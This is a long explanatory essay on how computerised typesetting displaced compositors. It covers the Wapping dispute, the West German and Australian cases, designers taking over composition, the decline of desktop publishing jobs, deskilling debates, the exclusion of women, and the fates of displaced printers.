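Murdoch's company had built a large printing plant at Wapping but could not agree with the unions on how to staff it. During 1985 it secretly fitted the plant with a computerised newsroom, while letting the unions believe it was for a new evening paper, the *London Post*. It also demanded flexible working, a no-strike clause and an end to the closed shop. The unions balloted their members and called a strike on 24 January 1986.

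The company immediately sent the strikers dismissal notices. Its lawyers had advised that workers dismissed during a strike could not claim redundancy pay or compensation for unfair dismissal if the company treated them all alike. Dismissing them this way saved an estimated £40 million. The rule came from a 1978 Act passed under a Labour government, so mass dismissal did not depend on Thatcher's laws.

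Thatcher's laws did make it much harder for other workers to help the strikers. A separate subsidiary ran the Wapping plant, so in law the strikers were picketing a company that didn't employ them. When SOGAT '82, the largest of the print unions, told its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle Murdoch's papers, a court fined it and seized its assets.

The electricians' union, the EETPU, helped the company recruit the new production workers, many of them from Southampton. Most of the journalists also went to Wapping, although their union urged them not to, and typed their stories straight into the system. Murdoch expected railway workers to refuse to carry the papers, so he used the haulage company TNT to distribute them by road. Demonstrators gathered outside the plant for a year, and police arrested more than 1,200 people, but the papers kept appearing.

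By one count, 670 production workers at Wapping produced as many newspapers as 6,800 people had at the old plants. This ten-to-one ratio greatly overstates the effect of computerised typesetting. Most of the dismissed workers ran the presses, packed papers or did clerical work rather than setting type. Because Wapping's presses were conventional, much of the saving came from smaller crews rather than better machines. TNT's drivers also did part of the distribution.

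The dispute ended on 5 February 1987, after 54 weeks. The dismissed workers received roughly £60 million in compensation, about £10,000 each, but they did not get their jobs back, and the print unions remained shut out of the plant. If these estimates are right, the company paid more than it had saved on redundancy pay. But it had dismissed the whole workforce overnight and no longer had to bargain with the chapels.

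Other publishers moved fast. Shah launched a national daily, *Today*, in March 1986 with computerised production and an agreement with the EETPU. By 1988 nearly all the national papers had left Fleet Street or were leaving, mostly for the old docks of east London, and had adopted Wapping's working methods. Most cut staff through negotiated redundancy rather than dismissal. The unions could do little but bargain over the payments, because everyone now knew that a publisher could dismiss its printers and keep publishing if the unions refused a deal.

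### Eight years of protection in West Germany

West German printers settled the same question in 1978. Their union, IG Druck und Papier, began strikes at four newspapers on 28 February, and employers responded with lockouts across the country (Hensche 2019, *Arbeitskämpfe in der Druckindustrie*). The head of the federal employment agency mediated, and the two sides reached an agreement on 20 March.

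The union did not expect to save most of the jobs. Hensche, who later led its successor, writes that the loss was foreseeable and unpreventable, so the union fought over who would do the remaining work. Its most awkward problem was that publishers could now type text themselves and send it to the printer ready to use. The union considered copying a practice from the American clothing industry and having printers handle only material with a union label. It dropped the idea because the newspaper and magazine publishers' associations joined the talks in 1977, so one agreement could cover both the printing works and the newsroom.

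*Metalltarifrunde in Nordwürttemberg/Nordbaden 1978* (1978), a collection of documents named after a metalworkers' settlement, also contains the full text of the printing agreement.

| Subject | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Page makeup, design of non-standard advertisements, and correction on screen (except as part of editing) | Skilled print workers, especially typesetters, would do this work | Eight years from the date the employer converted the task |
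| Typing text into the system | Displaced print workers had first claim | Only where other staff had not done the typing before |
| Journalists' typing | Employers could not make editors type in other people's copy | Editors might have to type their own first drafts if that was already the custom |
| Pay | Typesetters who moved to a lower grade of screen work kept the difference | Most other workers' supplements ran out over six pay rounds |
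| Retraining within the company | Full pay | 13 weeks |
| A job in another town | One and a half times the removal costs, and any lost wages | One year of wages |

Typesetters could be sure of the full eight years only if their employer converted by the end of 1980, because the agreement guaranteed this clause only until the end of 1988. An employer could also hire other people if no suitable print workers were available, or if following the rule would make employees already affected lose their jobs.

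Hensche says the agreement largely prevented dismissals, even though most of the more than 50,000 jobs in the affected departments eventually went. He had an interest in saying so, but government statistics give him some support. The number of typesetters fell by about 8,100 between 1976 and 1985, to 35,000, according to *Beschäftigungswandel in der Druckerei- und Vervielfältigungsindustrie vor dem Hintergrund technischer Änderungen* (Dostal 1988), a study from the federal institute for employment research. That is a decline of 2.3 per cent a year, a rate that would halve their number in 30 years. In the years Dostal examined, typesetters' unemployment rate never exceeded the average for all occupations.

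The number of men fell by 11,800, more than the total did, because the number of women rose by 3,700. Typesetting jobs disappeared faster, at 3.8 per cent a year, at newspapers and publishers, where direct input had the most effect.

The agreement deserves only part of the credit. Most of the fall in West German printing employment came before it, between 1970 and 1976, when it dropped from about 280,000 workers to 230,000. Demand for print then grew, which helped everybody in the trade. Employers had also cut the number of apprentice typesetters from 5,200 in 1973 to 2,300 a few years later. Dostal's figures stop in 1985, the year PageMaker appeared, before desktop publishing could have had much effect.

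### Australia: the same loss by another route

Australia had one dominant printing union, whereas London had rival unions. When the Printing and Kindred Industries Union was formed in 1966, it represented 50,000 of the industry's 53,000 union members, including compositors, press workers and bookbinders. Australia had no national agreement like Germany's, but public tribunals settled many disputes and issued binding awards on pay and conditions.

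In 1976 the union still struck for eight and a half weeks against the newspaper company John Fairfax and Sons over computerised typesetting.

It did not save the trade either. The historian Jesse Adams Stein, quoted by the Old Treasury Building museum in Melbourne, says that compositing had disappeared entirely by the mid to late 1980s. Stein attributes this to desktop publishing, which removed the need for a compositor to handle text a second time. At *The Age*, Melbourne's main broadsheet, women in the classified advertising room took over some of the typing.

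The union shrank much more slowly than the trade, from 60,000 members in 1970 to 43,000 in 1992, or 1.5 per cent a year. It would have shrunk slightly faster had it not absorbed smaller unions. It could survive the loss of the compositors because it still had members in the pressroom and in paper and packaging plants, whereas the ITU had few other members and could not.

### Why London was different

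Priemel's explanation starts with the closed shop, which let unions control who could enter the trade. German and Scandinavian unions had never had this control, so they had less to defend and made concessions earlier. British and French unions did have it, and took great risks to keep it. In France, a dispute at the newspaper *Le Parisien libéré* lasted more than two years, from 1975 to 1977.

New York is a problem for this explanation, because its compositors also controlled hiring and still traded their veto for a guarantee. One difference is that a single local represented them all and could sign a contract that bound them. In London, national officials could agree a plan, but hundreds of chapels from competing unions had to work under it, and any of them could stop a newspaper. A publisher who paid one chapel for its consent could still face a higher demand from the next.

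Union rivalry also gave Murdoch his new workforce. The EETPU had few members in newspaper production, so it had much to gain from Wapping and little to lose. West Germany had no comparable rival union ready to take over the work. One union covered all the printing trades, and the unions for journalists and office staff took part in the 1978 talks.

Even before the Thatcher reforms, a British employer could dismiss everyone who took part in a lawful strike, because striking broke the contract of employment. In Germany a lawful strike only suspended the contract. Thomson could have dismissed its printers in 1978, but it would have had no one to print its papers. Dismissal became practical only for a publisher with another plant and people to run it. The laws of the 1980s then helped to keep that plant supplied and its papers delivered.

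British staffing agreements applied to particular newspapers and chapels, so Murdoch could escape them by moving production to a second plant two miles away. A second plant would have been less useful to a German publisher, because the 1978 agreement covered the whole country.

By 1985 regional papers such as Portsmouth's were negotiating direct input with their unions, so British law did not make mass dismissal inevitable. Relations between employers and unions were generally better outside London.

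Timing made all of this worse for the London printers. They had a veto from 1976 to 1986, but it gave them much less bargaining power by the end. In 1976 direct input was still fairly new, and publishers needed compositors' help to introduce it. By 1986 American newspapers had used it for years, so Murdoch could buy a proven system and switch it on. More than three million people in Britain were also unemployed, which made it easy to find replacements.

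### Did delay cost jobs or only postpone the loss?

Delay mainly affected when compositors lost their trade. The trade almost disappeared in all these countries, whatever terms its unions had won, and also in parts of London printing that had no veto like Fleet Street's. Cannon thought the occupation was flourishing in 1961, but when he returned many years later to the firm where he had been an apprentice, he found no compositors, only less skilled computer operators.

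British compositors benefited from the delay. Compositors at *The New York Times* stopped setting hot metal in 1978, but those at some of Murdoch's papers were still setting it at the start of 1986, on some of the best wages in British manual work.

But delay could increase the number of people who lost their jobs at the end. Suppose a newspaper had 1,000 compositors in 1976 and 3.5 per cent of them left each year. By 1986 it would have 700 if it replaced nobody who left, and 1,000 if it replaced everyone. All 1,000 composing jobs would disappear either way, but replacing everyone would leave at least 300 more people facing dismissal. It is uncertain how much London's composing rooms kept hiring, but unions that insisted on fixed staffing levels were pushing employers to replace people who left.

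Workers in other departments probably lost jobs because of the delay. Direct input threatened compositors but had little effect on how many people were needed to run a press or tie up bundles. If the unions had accepted the 1976 plan, the pressroom would also have shrunk, but through voluntary departures and with the chapels still there to negotiate. The dispute over direct input ended with the chapels' removal from Murdoch's papers, which also ended the staffing agreements in every other department.

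Delay also concentrated the job losses into a few years. If newspapers convert evenly over 25 years, 4 per cent of the original jobs disappear each year. If they all hold out and then convert within three years, as most of Fleet Street did after Wapping, a third of the jobs disappear each year, and the people who held them are looking for work at the same time.

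## Who did the work afterwards, and was the skill lost?

After the compositors had gone, software did much of the work of composing newspapers, brochures and books, and designers, editors and office staff did the rest as part of other jobs. Desktop publishing was a separate occupation for a while, but that occupation then shrank even faster than the trade it had replaced. Researchers disagree about what happened to the compositors' skill, partly because they measure skill in different ways.

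### Why designers began to set their own type

In the 1980s, the economist James Bessen developed desktop publishing software that showed a page on screen much as it would print, according to BU Law's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment*. He later studied the change his software had helped to cause.

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) explains why designers took over page composition from typesetters. When typesetters composed the pages, a designer who wanted a change had to mark the proof, send it back and wait for a new version. Once software could show each change immediately, it made more sense for designers to compose the pages themselves.

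Having designers set type themselves could be worthwhile even if they were much slower at it than compositors. Suppose a compositor needs three hours to set a brochure, which then goes through three rounds of changes. In each round, the designer spends an hour marking and checking proofs, and the compositor spends an hour making corrections. A designer working on screen might need five hours to set the brochure but only half an hour for each round.

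| Hours of work | With a compositor | Designer alone |
|---|---|---|
| First setting | 3 | 5 |
| Compositor's corrections | 3 | 0 |
| Designer's work on changes | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 9 | 6.5 |

In this invented example, the total falls by more than a quarter, and nobody waits days for a proof. The compositor loses six hours of work and the designer gains three and a half. Bessen calls this substitution between occupations, in which designers with computers replaced typesetters.

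According to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not*, designers could produce mock-ups much faster on a computer, and some used the time saved to show clients more alternatives. The drafts looked so finished that one typesetter printed work in progress on blue paper to remind clients it was not final.

Bessen contrasts this with weaving. Machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought much more cloth once it was cheaper. Growing demand had also saved compositors' jobs after the Linotype arrived. Demand for print rose again between 1985 and 1998, but it didn't save them this time because designers were by then composing many of the extra pages.

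Bessen also tested the idea on detailed American occupations from 1980 to 2013. An average level of computer use within an occupation was associated with employment growing about 1.7 percentage points a year faster. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers, which offset about three quarters of the gain and left a net 0.45 points a year.

These results fit the typesetters' story but are weak evidence for it. Compositors' numbers fell even though they were using computers long before most designers. Bessen also relies on a proxy for automation, the share of workers who use computers. This share had a correlation of 0.45 with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation is, so either measure explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

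### How many of the lost jobs did this replace?

Desktop publishing jobs replaced only a minority of the jobs lost, and only for a few years. The table compares desktop publishers with all the American prepress trades, including compositors.

| | 1970 | 2006 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepress trades | 203,000 | 71,000, or 119,000 with job printers | 24,700 |
| Fall since 1970 | | 84,000 to 132,000 | About 178,000 |
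| Desktop publishers | None | 32,000 | 4,600 |
| Share of the fall offset | | 24 to 38% | Less than 3% |

Graphic designers are a much larger group. The United States had 265,900 of them in 2024, according to official figures in O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*. That is more than the number of compositors in any census from 1920 to 1970. But most of these designers would have had work without desktop publishing, so the relevant measure is how much the profession grew because of it.

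Designers could have made up the rest of the loss, about 174,000 jobs, only if there were no more than about 92,000 of them in 1970. This is possible, but the 1970 census did not count graphic designers separately from other designers and artists. Even growth on that scale would not prove that designers replaced typesetters one for one, because the labour force roughly doubled after 1970 and many designers now work on websites and other things that compositors never made.

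We can also estimate the transfer from how designers spend their time. If today's graphic designers spend a tenth of their hours on tasks that compositors used to do, they are doing the work of about 27,000 full-time compositors. If they spend a quarter, the figure is about 66,000. Nobody has measured the share, but even 66,000 is well under half the number of jobs lost.

Designers have recently taken over more composition, but their numbers have not grown. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Graphic Designers* reproduces an official count of 266,300 for 2016 and a forecast of 12,500 more jobs by 2026. The count reached 270,900 in 2022, according to O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*, but by 2024 it was slightly below the 2016 level. Bessen's account therefore fits the first years of desktop publishing better than the past decade.

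These counts leave out managers who lay out reports and school secretaries who make newsletters. Their employers pay for this time, but no statistic records it as typesetting. If one American worker in a hundred spent an hour a week laying out pages, the total would equal about 43,000 full-time jobs, more than the remaining prepress technicians and desktop publishers combined.

Bessen distinguishes automating work from transferring it to someone else. An airline ticket kiosk transfers the agent's work to the passenger, and the work may take longer in total. Desktop publishing did both. It removed the labour of dividing words and pasting up columns, and it moved the remaining decisions to whoever was at the keyboard. The fall in compositors' employment therefore overstates how much labour society saved.

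### The replacement occupation

Around 2000, official forecasters expected desktop publishing to be one of the ten fastest-growing occupations of the coming decade, according to Bright Hub's *Where Are the Desktop Publishing Jobs*. Employment was already close to its peak. The government's careers guide, as reprinted by the educational website Edinformatics, gives 35,000 jobs for 2002, and a survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, found 34,280.

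The other counts below come from later editions of the careers guide.

| Year | Desktop publishers | Official forecast at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 35,000 | Faster growth than average to 2012 | 22,600 by 2010 |
| 2006 | 32,000 | Up 1% by 2016 | 22,600 by 2010 |
| 2010 | 22,600 | Down 15% by 2020, to 19,300 | 8,200 in 2020 |
| 2020 | 8,200 | Down 12% by 2030, to 7,200 | 4,600 by 2025 |
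| 2025 | 4,600 | Down 14% by 2035, to 4,000 | |

Employment fell by an average of 8.4 per cent a year between 2002 and 2025, a rate that halves employment about every eight years. The decline sped up from 9.6 per cent a year in the 2010s to 10.9 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Prepress technicians' jobs disappeared much more slowly over roughly the same period.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected a rapid decline after 2010, but its forecast for 2020 was still more than twice the number of jobs that remained. Employment fell below the 2030 level in the table's next forecast less than five years after that forecast was made. The current forecast implies a decline of only about 1.5 per cent a year. It could be right if the remaining jobs are unusually hard to replace, but the recent figures show no sign of such a slowdown.

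The guide's explanation has hardly changed in twenty years. *Desktop Publishers*, the chapter with figures for 2006, says that more people were learning the basic skills as part of other jobs, and that organisations were putting material on the web instead of printing it. The newest version, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers*, says that graphic designers, web designers and editors are taking over the work. Cheap, easy page layout had created the desktop publishers' jobs, but they lost them as layout became easier still.

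Part of the fall may be due to jobs being renamed. In 2006 people doing this work also had titles such as layout artist, web publications designer and even compositor. Someone who added websites to their work could move into another occupational category while staying in the same job. The exact rate of decline is therefore uncertain, though relabelling alone is unlikely to explain the loss of seven in every eight jobs.

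### Was the craft broken up?

The best-known argument that technology destroys skill comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). As Lewis explains in *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry* (1997), Braverman held that managers use machines to separate the planning of work from its execution. In his account, workers' knowledge passes to management or into the machine, and the workers lose control over how they do the job. The economist Andrew Zimbalist applied this argument to printing in a 1979 collection of case studies.

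Line-ending software fits part of this description very well, because it replaced the compositor's judgement with rules somebody else had written.

Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, looked for the same process using time-series analysis of annual figures for the American printing industry from 1931 to 1978. They found that printers' skill had declined, largely because employers had adopted techniques that needed more capital and less labour. In their account, falling profit margins after the Second World War pushed large printing firms towards computerised typesetting, which made the work more routine.

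Skill is hard to measure across half a century. The study uses wages, so it counts a fall in printing craftsmen's pay advantage over other workers as a loss of skill. But printers' wages also depended on how easily they could stop a newspaper from coming out. Suppose compositors earn 40 per cent more than comparable workers, with 20 percentage points due to skill and 20 to their union. If the union's share falls to 10 points, the advantage drops to 30 per cent, which the study would count as a loss of skill even though the compositors know as much as before.

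*Accounting for Labor's Share* (Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich, 1984) found that workers' power, particularly the extent of union membership, raised labour's share of income in printing between 1946 and 1978. So although wages are good evidence that printers' position got worse, they can't separate lost skill from lost bargaining power, especially as computerised typesetting reduced both. The figures also stop in 1978, the year *The New York Times* gave up hot metal, so they can't show what designers later learned.

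Historians have other objections to Braverman. *Apprenticeship and Deskilling in Britain, 1850–1914* lists several, including that he ignored workers' resistance and how different labour and product markets alter the result. The history of typesetting supports these critics. Union printers took over the Linotype and kept most of their craft, and West German typesetters won a temporary claim to work on screen. Wallace and Kalleberg themselves accept that relations between employers and workers influence how an industry uses technology.

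### What the remaining workers had to know

In spring 1995, Lewis formally interviewed 48 people, most of them at six Midwestern printing firms that were replacing manual film assembly with computers. Some of the film assemblers, or strippers, had moved to computers and others still worked by hand at light tables, so Lewis could ask about both jobs.

The workers still at the light tables had clearly lost skilled work. Computers handled the difficult jobs and left them with small repairs, which one man described as "easy type corrections, just easier stuff". Several missed the challenge of fitting a complicated page together.

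The workers who had moved to computers disagreed about the new work. One enjoyed solving new problems each day. Another said he felt helpless when the result was wrong, because he could no longer see and handle what he was making. A third had found film assembly monotonous and thought the computer much more challenging, though he said the programs were getting easier.

Their old knowledge was still useful. A supervisor thought it easier to teach computing to a printer than printing to someone who knew computers. An experienced stripper said a newcomer could get a result on screen without understanding trapping, the slight overlapping of neighbouring colours so that no white gap appears if the plates are out of line. But a worker at another firm said strippers' long experience was no longer needed.

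Lewis concluded that the old job had lost skill, but that the effect on people who had changed jobs was "not clear-cut". His interviews are better than wage figures at showing what workers had to know. They are a poor guide to how many benefited, because he spoke to people who still had jobs, and one of the six firms had dismissed many of its strippers. Veterans also had reasons to exaggerate how hard the old craft was, and those who had retrained had reasons to speak well of the new one.

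The firms' motives fit Braverman's theory less well. Customers at one firm were already sending their work on disks, and the head of another said the change had been forced on him. Managers gained control over some of the work, but these firms seem to have converted mainly to keep their customers.

A compositor's skill had several parts, and they did not all go to the same place.

| What a compositor knew | Who or what supplies it now |
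|---|---|
| Where to end a line and divide a word | Layout software |
| How to build a page from metal, or later from pasted paper | Nobody needs it |
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar | Writers and editors, with software |
| How type should look on the page | Designers, or the software's default settings |
| How to prepare a page for the press | Prepress technicians and software |

A study of the composing room alone would show losses in all five, while a study of designers would show a gain in the fourth and might miss the rest. Occasional users who accept the default settings need very little of this knowledge. Their pages may be worse than a compositor's would have been, but they are good enough for simple jobs such as a parking notice.

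Training requirements suggest that the work became easier to enter. According to the current careers guide, desktop publishers typically need a two-year associate's degree and about a month of on-the-job training. Compositors served a six-year apprenticeship, though its length partly reflected union policy. According to the guide's 2006 edition, many employers wanted experienced people because it took a long time to become good at desktop publishing.

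Designers did not obviously earn more for taking on typesetting. The blog Chemjobber (2014) quotes an article in which Bessen observed that the average designer still worked mainly in print and had seen no rise in wages, unlike designers with scarcer web and mobile skills. Between 2015 and 2025, graphic designers' median pay fell by 1.2 per cent after inflation, while that of web and digital interface designers rose by 17.8 per cent, according to Adobe's *Economic State of Creative Professions*. These figures compare different groups of people, so they do not show what any one designer would gain by learning web design. But they suggest that employers pay more for scarce skills, and typesetting was no longer scarce because almost every designer could do it.

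*Out of Sorts* (Brown, 2022) describes how the Macintosh transformed designers' tools and techniques and the way they divided their work. Designers gained control over their pages but lost the specialist who used to catch their mistakes.

### Who was allowed to be skilled?

London's compositors defended their skill against women as well as machines. The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn studied them for *Brothers* (1983), which Blackwell's says drew on interviews with fifty skilled print craftsmen.

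Cockburn's account of the keyboard shows how a skill could lose its value even when the technology didn't require it. The Linotype's 90 keys had their own layout, while most of the new machines used a typewriter's. Manufacturers could have kept the Linotype layout, and one did make such a keyboard. Operators could in principle have picked the layout they preferred at the start of each shift. But according to Whiki's *Cockburn 1983*, a scholar's notes on Cockburn's book, most manufacturers and employers thought it economically and politically important to get rid of the Linotype layout.

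The decision to use the typewriter keyboard layout made compositors' years of practice on the old layout almost worthless and put them in competition with every trained typist. But reporters and clerks already knew how to use a typewriter, so there was also an innocent reason for the change.

The men found the new work humiliating partly because it looked like a typist's. They were used to hot metal and heavy machinery, and now they sat at light plastic keyboards or handled paper and glue. Cockburn saw that this left them in an awkward position, because either typing took no skill and they had lost theirs, or it did take skill and many women were as skilled as they were.

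Earlier generations had openly defended excluding women as self-protection. In 1907 an official committee asked the general secretary of the London Society of Compositors, a Mr Naylor, why women should not do the job. He replied that people had always regarded it as men's work. When pressed, he agreed that nothing about the work was unsuitable for women.

Women in Edinburgh had already shown that they could do the work. Employers there trained women to replace striking compositors in 1872, and by the end of the century about 750 women were competing with the men. Women also operated many of the city's Monotype machines, which split typesetting between a keyboard and a separate caster. In 1910 the men demanded an end to this. Three hundred women signed a petition pointing out that women had worked as compositors in the city for nearly forty years and were fully competent on the machines. But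 the employers agreed to take on no new female learners until mid-1916 and to reserve the keyboards of all future composing machines for men.

Unions elsewhere could keep women out while appearing to offer them equal terms. When British typographical societies discussed admitting women in 1886, they could be confident that few employers would hire a woman at the full male rate. Only one woman joined the London society, and she resigned in 1898.

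Excluding women from training also created real differences in skill. In a 1904 study, Ramsay MacDonald, later prime minister, found that women in printing often became extraordinarily good at narrow tasks but never learned the whole trade. A union could then cite their lack of all-round skill as a reason to keep them out.

This history shows that compositors used "skill" partly as a bargaining claim. But the skill also seems to have been real, since even non-union employers had preferred printers to typists on the Linotype. By the 1970s software had removed many of the reasons for that preference, so the claim was much weaker. Cockburn's interviews are excellent evidence of how the men understood their work, but not of how quickly a typist could have learned it.

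Women entered the trade as it shrank. Cockburn, in *Os homens e a geração de mudanças*, describes how technological and organisational change opened the all-male work of English newspaper compositors to women. In West Germany, too, the number of women typesetters rose while the number of men fell. Hochwald, an anthropologist who studied New York's newspapers, found that the men's craft jobs were replaced partly by clerical "women's work" and partly by professional and technical jobs that both sexes held.

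This also complicates the evidence on wages. If an employer paid a woman less for keyboard work because it now counted as clerical, a study that used pay to measure skill would record a decline in skill, even if she typed as quickly and accurately as the man she replaced.

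## What happened to the displaced printers?

At America's big unionised newspapers, most compositors still had a job after computers took over their work. They learned to type or to paste up pages, had less and less of this work to do, and stayed until they retired or accepted a buyout. Compositors in commercial printing shops had no job guarantee, and in New York many of them took turns being unemployed. Researchers know much less about those who left printing altogether.

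Hochwald's *Cold Type* (1988) is the fullest account of New York's newspaper printers. It is an anthropological study based on fieldwork between 1980 and 1982, including interviews with 35 printers. The table combines its figures with APWU's for the *Washington Post* and with the dismissals at Wapping.

| Route | Who took it | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the same employer, often with too little to do | Newspaper compositors with job guarantees | About 500 at the *Post* in 1980, half the number in 1974; 350 to 500 at each New York paper |
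| Buyout or early retirement | In New York, mainly the younger regular printers | About a fifth of the *Post*'s regular printers at the first offer |
| Shared work, with spells of unemployment | Compositors in New York's unionised commercial shops | About 1,200 |
| Dismissal | Workers without a guarantee, as at Wapping | About 6,000 there, few of them compositors |
| Another trade, or a business of their own | Some of those who took buyouts | Unknown |

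### Retraining for work that was also disappearing

The ITU insisted that every guaranteed printer in New York learn all the new processes, so that publishers could not later claim to need outside specialists. It then divided the work into four jobs. Linotype operators typed advertisements, and hand compositors pasted up pages. Proofreaders tallied computer codes to measure how much each department used the system. The machinists, who had repaired the Linotypes, now maintained terminals and computer printers.

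At *The New York Times*, the training took eight weeks, and the printers said scornfully that "typists" had taught it. One former Linotype operator thought any high school girl could do his new job. But a man with 48 years in the composing room preferred the new equipment because it was cleaner and kept changing. He had wanted to see whether he could adapt to it.

The printers were less nostalgic than Hochwald had expected. They missed using their old skills, but when asked what had affected them most, they first mentioned the uncertainty of their jobs. They worried about what would happen when the 1974 contract expired, although its job guarantee had no end date and both the foreman and the union's representative kept telling them so. The oldest man interviewed had worked on the railways during the First World War, and remembered that the firemen lost their jobs when diesel engines replaced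 steam. The union and the publishers renewed the contract in 1984 and kept the guarantee.

Retraining did little to help printers find work elsewhere. The exceptions were the machinists, who could repair terminals in other offices, but each composing room had only two or three machinists. The director of the union's retraining programme wished that the printers had learned more layout and design as apprentices. They could then have moved into the newspapers' art departments as designers, an occupation that soon took over much of the printers' work.

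Elsewhere, some printers resented being told to retrain. Westword's *The Castle on the Hill*, a newspaper feature about a retirement home for printers, tells the story of Elmo Collins, the union's chief negotiator at the *Toledo Blade* in Ohio. In the 1960s Collins visited a plant in Indiana where ordinary typists, punching tape for typesetting machines, set twice as much type as the *Blade*'s printers and made fewer mistakes. Back home, he urged the members to learn the new methods before somebody else did. Some accused him of giving in, and many printers sneered at paste-up as "cutting paper dolls".

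Collins was right about the technology, but there were too few new jobs for retraining to save most of his members. A big-city newspaper had needed as many as 30 printers and 20 proofreaders for the daily stock-market tables, which later arrived by computer and needed almost no handling. Most of those who did retrain ended up doing paste-up. Lewis quotes a 1987 study of newspapers by Kalleberg and colleagues, which described many composing-room workers as "relegated" to this work. Page software was about to eliminate paste-up jobs as well.

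### Full pay and not enough work

A composing-room foreman told Hochwald that each page took 26 hours of printers' labour when he started. He cut this to 22 by using fewer substitutes, and automation then reduced it to about eight. At that rate, a newspaper with the same number of pages needed little more than a third of the printers it had before. Even if half of them had left, as at the *Daily News* by 1981, the rest would have been idle for more than a quarter of their time.

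The printers divided the idle time among themselves, as they had once divided the work. Every day some of them clocked in and went home, and colleagues clocked them out at the end of the shift. If the foreman sent for one of the missing men, somebody else did the job. Almost everyone knew about the arrangement, but nobody mentioned it openly.

Being paid to do little was better than unemployment, but many of the men did not enjoy it. They had worked with the same people for at least ten years, with no newcomers, and they quarrelled. One printer came back from sick leave to find a colleague standing in his usual place at the paste-up boards. The argument ended with him shouting, "Why don't you retire and go to a home?" Hochwald concluded that enforced idleness and the lack of demand for their labour were the greatest break with the past, more than the loss of the craft.

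Helen Zalph of the *Daily News*, in the History Matters interview, was grateful for the guarantee but missed the old composing room, where she could stand at one end and see everybody at work. By 1981 the printers were scattered among small rooms and cubicles. She thought the new system had largely destroyed their pride in the craft, because the computer now handled the typefaces and sizes for them. She accepted that the paper no longer needed so many printers.

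An employer that had to keep paying its printers might still try to make them want to leave by giving them unwelcome work. At the *Chicago Sun-Times*, 96 printers could keep their full rate of pay until they retired, resigned or died, according to CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*. But from 1997 their contract let the company move them to other work at the same rate, and the company announced plans to make 15 of them door-to-door salespeople. The printers fought this as age discrimination and won.

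### Who took the money?

The 35 printers Hochwald interviewed had an average age of 62. The youngest, whom colleagues called "the kid", was 42, and the oldest was still working at 84. Eighteen of them could already have retired on a full pension, but working paid about twice as much.

Most of the printers who had taken the early-retirement bonus and left by 1980 were younger than those who stayed. They were entitled to larger payments and had more years to benefit from a fresh start, and some used the money to open a small business, typically a print shop. The men who remained either thought they were too old to start a business or lacked the capital. Many had become printers because they wanted security. Two had written for army newspapers during the Second World War and turned down journalism jobs afterwards because printing seemed safer.

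Printers also had reasons besides money for staying. Hochwald makes this point with reference to the sociologists Theresa Rogers and Nathalie Friedman, who had visited the composing rooms shortly before. Their book *Printers face automation* (1980) compares printers who chose early retirement with those who did not. Hochwald's own interviews suggest some of the other reasons. Several men were proud of having mastered the new machines, and their friends were still in the composing room. Retired printers often dropped in to visit and kept their places on the bowling teams.

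This evidence comes mostly from people who stayed. It explains fairly well why an older man would turn down a buyout, but it provides little information about whether the younger men's print shops survived or how many younger men went into other trades. The younger men probably could not have matched their old pay in another printing job. Hochwald thought even they would have found this extremely difficult, and many of the new typesetting jobs outside the newspapers were badly paid and non-union.

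Printers could also no longer count on finding work in another town when local jobs were scarce. A union member had once been able to take his card to any union shop and look for work there, as the older compositors had done when the Linotype arrived. By 1980 most shops had stopped accepting these travellers because they had too little work for their own members.

### Taking turns to be unemployed

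Commercial printing shops in New York also had too little work, and their compositors had no job guarantee, so the union rotated the jobs. A printer worked for about nine months, long enough to qualify for state unemployment insurance, then gave up the job to a member whose benefits had run out. The union added to the state's payments from its own fund, so an unemployed printer received about 80 per cent of normal pay. Working members contributed about 16 per cent of their wages to the fund. Around 1,200 printers took part.

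If the benefits lasted 26 weeks, each printer would have spent 39 weeks in work and 26 out of it, so the 1,200 members would have shared about 720 jobs. Over the whole cycle, each would have received about 82 per cent of a full wage, counting the contributions, while working 60 per cent of the time. Without the scheme, 720 members could have kept their full pay and the other 480 would have had no job.

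Rotation therefore meant that every printer took a moderate loss instead of some losing their work permanently, partly at the expense of the state's insurance system. It also made the displacement harder to see, because official records would show a series of printers out of work for a few months each, even though two fifths of their jobs had gone for good.

In the years up to 1985, West German typesetters were no more likely to be unemployed than the average worker. It is unclear how often compositors elsewhere were unemployed for long periods.

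### What happened to earnings over a career?

No study of printers follows their incomes for decades after they lost their work. The best substitute is *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022), which covers Swedish workers in many shrinking occupations. It uses government records to total the 1986 to 2013 earnings of each person who was aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985, when the Swedish census sorted workers into about 1,400 occupations.

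The researchers used American figures to decide which occupations had declined. They compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, looked for occupations whose employment had fallen by more than a quarter, and matched these to the Swedish categories. In 1985 about 13 per cent of Swedish employees worked in an occupation that later declined by this measure.

Edin and colleagues compared these workers with others of the same sex, age and education who lived in the same county and had similar earnings in 1985. Comparing them with everyone else would be misleading, because people with poor prospects may have been more likely to choose an occupation that would later decline, while ambitious people may have seen the decline coming and avoided it. Some comparisons also took account of the handbook's forecast for each occupation. If forecasters expected two occupations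 to grow at the same rate and only one collapsed, the collapse probably surprised its workers too. The method depends on forecasts being wrong, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts for printing often were.

The average losses were small. Workers in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less over the 28 years than similar workers in other occupations, and about 2 per cent less than those in similar occupations and industries. Many limited their losses by changing occupation. Unemployment accounted for roughly a third of the working time they lost, and retraining for just under a tenth.

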